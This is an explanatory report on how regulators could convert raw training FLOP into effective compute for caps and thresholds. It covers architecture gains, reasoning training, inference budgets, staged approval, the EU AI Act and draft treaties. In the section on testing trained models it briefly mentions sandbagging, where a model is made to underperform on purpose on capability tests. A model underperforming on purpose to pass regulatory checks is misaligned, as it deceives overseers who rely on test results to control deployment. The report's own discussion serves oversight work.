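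These features would be hard to put into a regression as separate characteristics, because one coefficient can't capture an effect that varies with the recipe and the model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, higher numerical precision added 9 percentage points in the early recipe but made little difference once the researchers had improved everything else. With the larger mixture-of-experts model, it helped even in the improved recipe.

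The equation also applies only to a fixed pre-trained model and a fixed set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that combines pre-training compute, model size and reinforcement learning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues this research, focusing on the compute used to generate answers during training. A regulator needs the combined law to calculate how many FLOP of pre-training one FLOP of reinforcement learning can replace.

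Paired runs on small models may show no gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI suggests that such training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, though it matters greatly for models the size of GPT-4. By contrast, researchers could measure the gain from mixture-of-experts designs in small runs and see how it changed with scale.

### When no amount of compute is enough

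If an old recipe levels off below the new model's score, the compute needed to match that score is infinite. Suppose an old recipe has a ceiling of 0.52 and a new one has a ceiling of 0.61, as in the experiment with higher numerical precision. For simplicity, assume both start from a pass rate of 0.20 and have a C_mid of 2,000 chip-hours and a B of 1.

| Pass rate to match | Chip-hours with the old recipe | Chip-hours with the new recipe | Gain |
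|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,900 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 30,000 | 5,500 | 5.5 |
| 0.515 | 126,000 | 6,600 | 19 |
| 0.55 | no amount | 11,700 | infinite |

The estimated gain becomes unreliable well before it becomes infinite. Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs that a fitted ceiling has a margin of error of 0.02. At a pass rate of 0.50, the gain is 2.75 instead of 5.5 if the old ceiling is really 0.54, and infinite if the ceiling is 0.50.

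Economists face the same problem when a new product has no finite reservation price, and their answer depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve. For reasoning-trained models, the answer depends on whether the pass rate levels off or keeps rising slowly. Khatri and colleagues chose a curve with a ceiling because it fitted more reliably than a power law, which is reasonable but doesn't prove that the ceiling exists.

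Even a real ceiling applies only to one training recipe and one pre-trained model. The mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the latter's reinforcement-learning compute. A developer whose results have levelled off can therefore pre-train a larger model, so the gain may be infinite if we count only reinforcement-learning compute but finite if we count all training compute. However, Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text to pre-train a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than the largest runs of 2025, so for very large gains the equivalent run couldn't be carried out.

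A regulator can still apply a cap on effective compute when a model's estimated gain is infinite. A limit of 10^25 effective FLOP corresponds to the score that base-period methods reach with 10^25 FLOP, and that score must be below their ceiling. A model that scores above the ceiling is therefore over the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know by how much. Models close to the ceiling are harder to judge, as are planned runs whose scores nobody knows yet.

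A new method can also make the scale almost useless even when the gain is finite. By definition, a method that raises capability raises effective compute. Suppose each doubling of compute with the new method adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase did with the old one. Making the new method ten times as efficient then equals about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of about 10^10 on the old scale. Researchers who measured progress within the new method would report a tenfold improvement, while those who kept the old base period would report an improvement of about ten billion times.

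Both would be right, but the old scale would be a poor basis for a law because a 10% error in counting a new model's training compute would change its effective compute by a factor of 2.6. A regulator in that position would do better to adopt a new base period and decide again what level of capability to prohibit.

### Trading tokens for training

More inference compute, the computation a model does when it is used, can replace some training. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. Reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3.2, because the two factors multiply. The separation is incomplete, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended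 thinking. Turning on extended thinking multiplied the token count by a further 10 to 20.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of how much extra reinforcement learning it takes to match the gain from extra inference. Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much inference, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%. The increase in reinforcement learning raised the score roughly half as much, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from inference would take two such increases, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

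The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on the slopes. Using the rounded scores directly, instead of treating one slope as exactly half the other, gives about 4,300. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training recipes can more than double the slope. If the slope for reinforcement learning doubled, the figure would fall to 100, because a tenfold increase in either input would then be worth the same.

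Neither input can always replace the other. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks they couldn't complete before with any amount of inference. Ord argues that it does so largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so users get the full benefit only when they pay for those answers.

The number of tokens needed for a given result is falling as well. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at a low effort setting.

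Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the resulting fall in cost in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, they used the full cost of an answer, which accounts for the number of tokens, instead of the price per token. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of scoring 81.25% fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question in less than 18 months.

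The rate at which costs fell varied by type of task, as the gain from reasoning training does. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics, or 16-fold to 19-fold a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter in games, or about 7-fold to 9-fold a year. They also fell fastest for new capabilities, by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reached a score and 32% two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors arrive.

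Other estimates are somewhat lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Zhu, who also tried to measure the price per completed task, could not establish that it had fallen at all. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks, and that customers don't switch every time a cheaper model appears.

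None of these prices can be converted directly into training compute, because they also depend on profit margins, better chips and distillation. They still matter to a cap because, as answers become cheaper, users can afford more reasoning from a model that the regulator has already approved.

### Adding tokens to the regression

The design version of the regression can include effort through an interaction term, like the one that let an architecture's gain change with scale:

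capability = a + k × log10(C) + x × (g + t × log10(T/T₀))

C is now the total training compute, including reinforcement learning. The variable x is 1 for a reasoning-trained model and 0 for others. T is the number of tokens per answer, and T₀ is a reference length, here 1,000 tokens. The coefficient g is the number of points that reasoning training adds at the reference length, and t is the number of further points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The gain is:

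gain = 10^((g + t × log10(T/T₀))/k)

Suppose k is 10, g is 5 and t is 4. These values are invented, but they roughly match the split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where reasoning training contributed a factor of about 3.2 and using 10 to 20 times as many tokens contributed another 3.2.

| Effort setting | Tokens per answer | Points added | Gain | Raw FLOP allowed under a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
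| Low | 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 9 | 7.9 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| High | 100,000 | 13 | 20 | 5.0 × 10^23 |

A regulator who assumed low effort would allow a run of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At high effort, the resulting model would have an effective compute of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the limit, without further training.

A constant t is only an approximation, since extra reasoning must stop helping at some length, and does so sooner on easy tasks. On a task like creative writing, both g and t may be close to zero, and the gain close to 1. A regression can't estimate t if each model is tested at only one setting, because every difference in tokens is then also a difference between models. Testing one model at several settings solves this, and takes far less compute than paired training runs because it requires no training.

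### Which setting should count?

The simplest rule is to test every model with the same inference budget. This gives each model one score and makes comparisons fair, provided the budget is in FLOP. An equal number of tokens would favour large models, because a model with ten times as many active parameters uses ten times as much compute per token. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for 10,000 tokens.

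But users can exceed the test budget by choosing a higher setting, or by generating many answers and picking the best. The budget would also become looser over time, just as a fixed limit on training FLOP does, because newer models achieve more with each token. If t is 4, the fall from 43 million to 5 million tokens on FrontierMath would be worth almost 4 points, or a factor of about 2.4 in training compute.

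Alternatively, a developer could report the gain at each of several budgets. This would give more information than a single score, and it would reveal a model that is unremarkable at low effort but dangerous at high effort. The regulator would still have to choose the budget at which the limit applies.

A government could also keep inference out of the conversion and regulate it separately. The training limit would use the gain at short answer lengths, and another rule would cap the compute used per answer. This might work for models that run only on a company's own servers, but it would fail for models that anyone can download. It would also understate what reinforcement learning contributes if much of its value comes from making long answers useful.

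A reported curve seems the best of these for a cap, with the limit applied at the largest budget a determined user could plausibly afford. That budget has to allow for falling prices. If the price per token fell to a tenth after approval, the same money would buy ten times as many tokens, and with t at 4 the model's effective compute would rise by a factor of 2.5.

### What developers have disclosed

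Using released models to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning would require knowing how much compute each developer spent on it, which few have disclosed. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute came after pre-training. This is several times higher, but it concerns a different model and may include other kinds of training.

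OpenAI and xAI have described their reinforcement learning compute mainly in relative terms. Khatri and colleagues report an increase of more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios don't give the number of FLOP used for either model in each pair. In February 2026, Epoch AI concluded that there was too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a growth trend. The main published figure it knew of for progress in post-training was Anthropic's threefold improvement a year, which Anthropic called an informal estimate and did not explain.

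These gaps mattered less when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. When it uses 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out hardly changes the total. After two tenfold increases, with pre-training unchanged, it would use 3.75 times as much compute as pre-training, and leaving it out would understate the total by a factor of almost five.

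## What can a regulator do when the first model of a new kind appears?

The coefficient on a new characteristic becomes reliable only when several developers have built models with that characteristic. A regulator enforcing a cap can't wait that long, because the developer of the first such model needs a ruling before training starts.

The regulator also has little time. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, when the design is still a concept. Developers run scaling experiments (small runs that test how the design behaves as it grows) two to six weeks before training. The main run then takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers first notify the regulator three to four weeks before training, so a regulator who learns of a new architecture then has less than a month to estimate its gain before training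 starts.

### A run at 60% of the cap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap is 10^25 effective FLOP and a developer applies to train a model with 6 × 10^24 raw FLOP, or 60% of the cap. The model has a component that no earlier model had. The best estimate of the component's compute-equivalent gain is 2, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1 and 4.

| True gain | Effective compute (FLOP) | Share of the cap |
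|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 60% |
| 1.67 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 240% |

The run exceeds the cap if the gain is above 1.67. The chance of that is about two in three if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

Better data may not settle whether there was a breach. Even if 2 is the right central estimate, the regulator can be confident of a breach only if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.2. That is a demanding standard, since the choice of whether to count attention compute changed the estimated gain for Ling-mini-beta by about that much.

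### Five possible responses

| Response | Data needed | Delay | Main source of error | Ruling on the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count raw FLOP until data exist | Planned compute | None | Ignores the whole gain | Approve, at 60% of the cap |
| Impute from known characteristics | Declared design, existing coefficients | Days | Ignores the new component | Approve, at 90%, if known features give a gain of 1.5 |
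| Require small paired runs | Old and new designs trained at small scale | Weeks | Gain may change with scale | Depends on the extrapolation |
| Set a provisional multiplier | Expert judgement | Days to weeks | Experts may be far off in either direction | Refuse, at 120%, with a multiplier of 2 |
| Test the trained model | Scores on a capability scale | Months | Tests may miss abilities | None until training has begun |

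Counting raw FLOP is simple and predictable, but it usually understates the effective compute of a new design. Developers rarely use a new design for a very large run unless smaller experiments suggest that it is more efficient, so the true gain is probably above 1. A regulator could compensate by lowering the raw FLOP cap for everyone. In the example, protecting against a fourfold gain would mean a cap of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also restrict developers whose designs have no such gain.

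Imputation works better when a new model mostly combines familiar features in a new way. Suppose the example model is a mixture-of-experts model, and its activation ratio and granularity predict a gain of 1.5. Its effective compute is then 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the cap. But the calculation gives no weight to the model's new component, just as an imputed price for the first touchscreen computer would give no weight to the touchscreen. If the new component adds a further factor of 1.5, the true figure is 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the cap, and the regulator was wrong to approve the model.

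Paired runs provide evidence about the component itself. Suppose a laboratory trains the new design at 1% of the planned scale, with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and trains the old design with up to four times as much. Together the two runs use at most 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the main run's compute. If the main run takes 100 days, they would take at most five days on the same chips. Tuning both designs properly would take longer, though the developer's own scaling experiments may already cover much of the work on the new design.

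The regulator then has to extrapolate the result across a hundredfold increase in compute. Suppose the measured gain is 2. If it grows as quickly as in Tian and colleagues' formula, it will be about 3.2 at full scale, and the model will reach 1.9 × 10^25 effective FLOP. If it shrinks at the same rate, it will be about 1.3 and the run will be legal. For reasoning training, small runs may show no gain.

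Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could have resources dedicated to ablation studies, which remove one feature at a time to measure its effect. A public laboratory that ran these studies would have no reason to tune the new design badly. It could also maintain a set of well-tuned base-period models, so each application would require new runs of only one design.

Expert judgement is quick and can draw on unpublished evidence, but its error is hard to estimate. MIRI's forecast gives an 80% interval of 2 to 200 for the yearly rate of progress, even though many people have studied that rate. A single component should be easier to judge than a year's progress in the whole field, but it will have a shorter record.

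The regulator must also decide which point in the experts' range to use. With a multiplier of 2, the raw limit is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and there is an even chance that a run at that limit breaks the cap. If the regulator considers a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should approve a run only when the chance of a breach is below 10%. That requires a multiplier of 3.4 and a raw limit of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The experts' estimate is the same in both cases, so the regulator should publish the estimate and the safety margin separately so that developers can tell which one they are disputing.

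Testing the trained model takes account of everything the new component does, including effects nobody predicted. But tests come late and can miss abilities. Erben and colleagues warn that a model may fail a task because testers prompted it badly, and that developers can deliberately make a model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer may also release a different version from the one the regulator tested.

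### Approving a run in stages

These responses work better together. In the example, the regulator could first approve 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which keeps the model within the cap unless the gain is above 4. In a 100-day run, the developer would reach that point on about day 42. The regulator would then test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If the scores implied a gain of 1.5, the raw limit would be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer could finish the run. If they implied a gain of 2, the developer would have to stop at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

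The developer could also commit to a forecast of the checkpoint's scores. Erben and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which regulators ask developers to predict test results before full training and impose extra requirements on those who predict badly. If scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a checkpoint that scores 3 points above the forecast has about twice the effective compute the developer expected.

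Checkpoints are imperfect evidence. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model, so a checkpoint tends to score below a finished model trained with the same compute. An ordinary checkpoint also won't show the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which comes after pre-training. The regulator could ask the developer to finish a copy of the checkpoint and give it a standard course of reasoning training before the test. This would take extra compute and time, but it would avoid basing the decision on an artificially low score.

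Staged approval seems the best option for the example, because the regulator can let the run start without relying on the first estimate for all of it. The regulator would need the power to halt a run and a way to know how much compute the developer has used. Staged approval would also be expensive for developers, who might pay for most of a run and then have to stop.

### What European law does now

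The EU's AI Act uses raw FLOP to trigger extra duties, not to cap training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

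Article 51 requires the Commission to change the raw FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It gives no formula for doing so and no multiplier for particular designs, but the EU can correct the result for an individual model in either direction. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models.

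Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so more efficient methods don't automatically call for a lower one. They would lower it only as a last resort, because that could bring in many older models. If a smaller model is dangerous, they would have the Commission decide on it individually. This approach suits a reporting rule, but under a cap, the Commission would be deciding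 after the model existed.

The Commission has not adopted the higher figure. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to any update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, but they did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

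### How counting rules affect the estimates

In their study, Erben and colleagues give guidance on counting compute for mixture-of-experts models, distillation and merged models, but they expect future training methods to make the boundaries even less clear. The European Commission published its own rules in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

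In an annex, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count the compute that generates private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out failed experiments and the training of a parent model used for distillation.

Because these reports exclude parent models' compute, a regression based on them would make distilled models look far more efficient than they are. If such a model were also the first with a new architecture, the regression would attribute the parent's contribution to the architecture. A regulator that wanted to estimate efficiency gains would need the parent's compute reported separately, even if that compute didn't count towards the legal threshold.

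The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. The run in the example might really use 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and then any gain above 1.28 would put it over the cap. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the gain, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4, but it matters for a run near the cap.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training increased effective compute about tenfold for less than 20% more compute. A company that added such training to another firm's model would stay below the limit despite this increase.

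### Treaty drafts that restrict new methods

Some proposed treaties would ban large training runs outright. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has as its main provision a worldwide ban on training runs above an agreed amount of compute. MIRI released a more detailed draft in November 2025, and its *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement.

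In that draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set three limits in raw FLOP:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further if it already existed when the treaty took effect.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP requires approval and is subject to monitoring.

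An international technical body could change these limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. At first, the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The limits would apply equally to every design, so the draft has no equivalent of a compute multiplier.

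Scher and colleagues propose a draft treaty under which training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, including architectures, training algorithms and ways of preparing data. Inspectors from both countries would check the code before training. The draft also bans research into more capable general AI. They justify this ban partly by citing the transformer, whose estimated gain of 7.2 equals about two years of average progress. A similar advance could undermine the treaty with little warning.

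Inspectors would refuse a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, 60% of this draft's cap, if it used an unlisted component. They would refuse it whether the component's gain was 1 or 4, so nobody would have to estimate the gain first. But the technical body would still need evidence about the gain before adding the component to the list. Approval is also all or nothing, whereas a multiplier could allow the component in smaller runs. And a listed component's gain could still grow with scale, so approval based on small experiments would carry the same risk as extrapolating from paired runs.

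Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but consider this impossible before training because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They also acknowledge that their treaty would fail if a kind of AI that needs far less compute succeeded. Effective compute has the same weakness. If a dangerous model needed only a few unmonitored chips, a regulator could use an accurate multiplier to set the limit but not to enforce it.

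### What a regulator would have to collect

All five responses need better information than outsiders usually have. The table lists what a regulator would need to estimate coefficients for the three difficult kinds of model.

| Subject | Information to collect | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | FLOP in each stage of training, number of tokens | Only what the developer reports |
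| Mixture of experts | Total and active parameters, activation ratio, granularity under one definition | The design of downloadable models, but rarely of others |
| Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning compute, length of generated answers, the pre-trained model used | Very little |
| Modalities | Amount of each kind of data, how images and sound become tokens, any frozen parts | Some of the design of downloadable models |
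| Data | Sources and mixture, synthetic data, parent models | General descriptions |
| Capability | Scores at several inference budgets | Many scores, often at only one budget |
| Experiments | Paired runs, scaling experiments, failed runs | Very little |

There is little public evidence about the leading models of 2026. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. Epoch AI found that data on post-training compute were still scarce in early 2026. A regulator relying on public sources would therefore know the scores of the best models but not most of the characteristics that might explain them.

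The EU already has a channel for confidential reports. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep records of their architecture, training process, data and compute, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt, unless the Act classifies them as posing systemic risk. The Commission must protect trade secrets in these records.

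Better compute figures alone would improve the regression. In the earlier example, twofold errors in outside estimates made a twofold gain look fourfold. With a typical error of 30%, the gain would look about 2.2-fold. Confidential reports could also identify distilled models and separate reinforcement learning from pre-training.

The base period would remain a weak point. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the records that matter most for a base-period line may arrive last.

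When only one company uses a design, publishing the design's coefficient would reveal to rivals how much the design helps. But if the regulator kept the coefficient secret, that company would be the only outsider able to challenge it. The regulator could let independent experts check the calculation in confidence, or publish only the resulting limit for the run, though anyone who knew the cap could work out the multiplier from that limit.

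The treaty draft would require more than the EU does. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to give the technical body supervised access to all training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. Inspectors could then arrange paired runs at the developer's facility and make a first estimate of the gain before the main run began.
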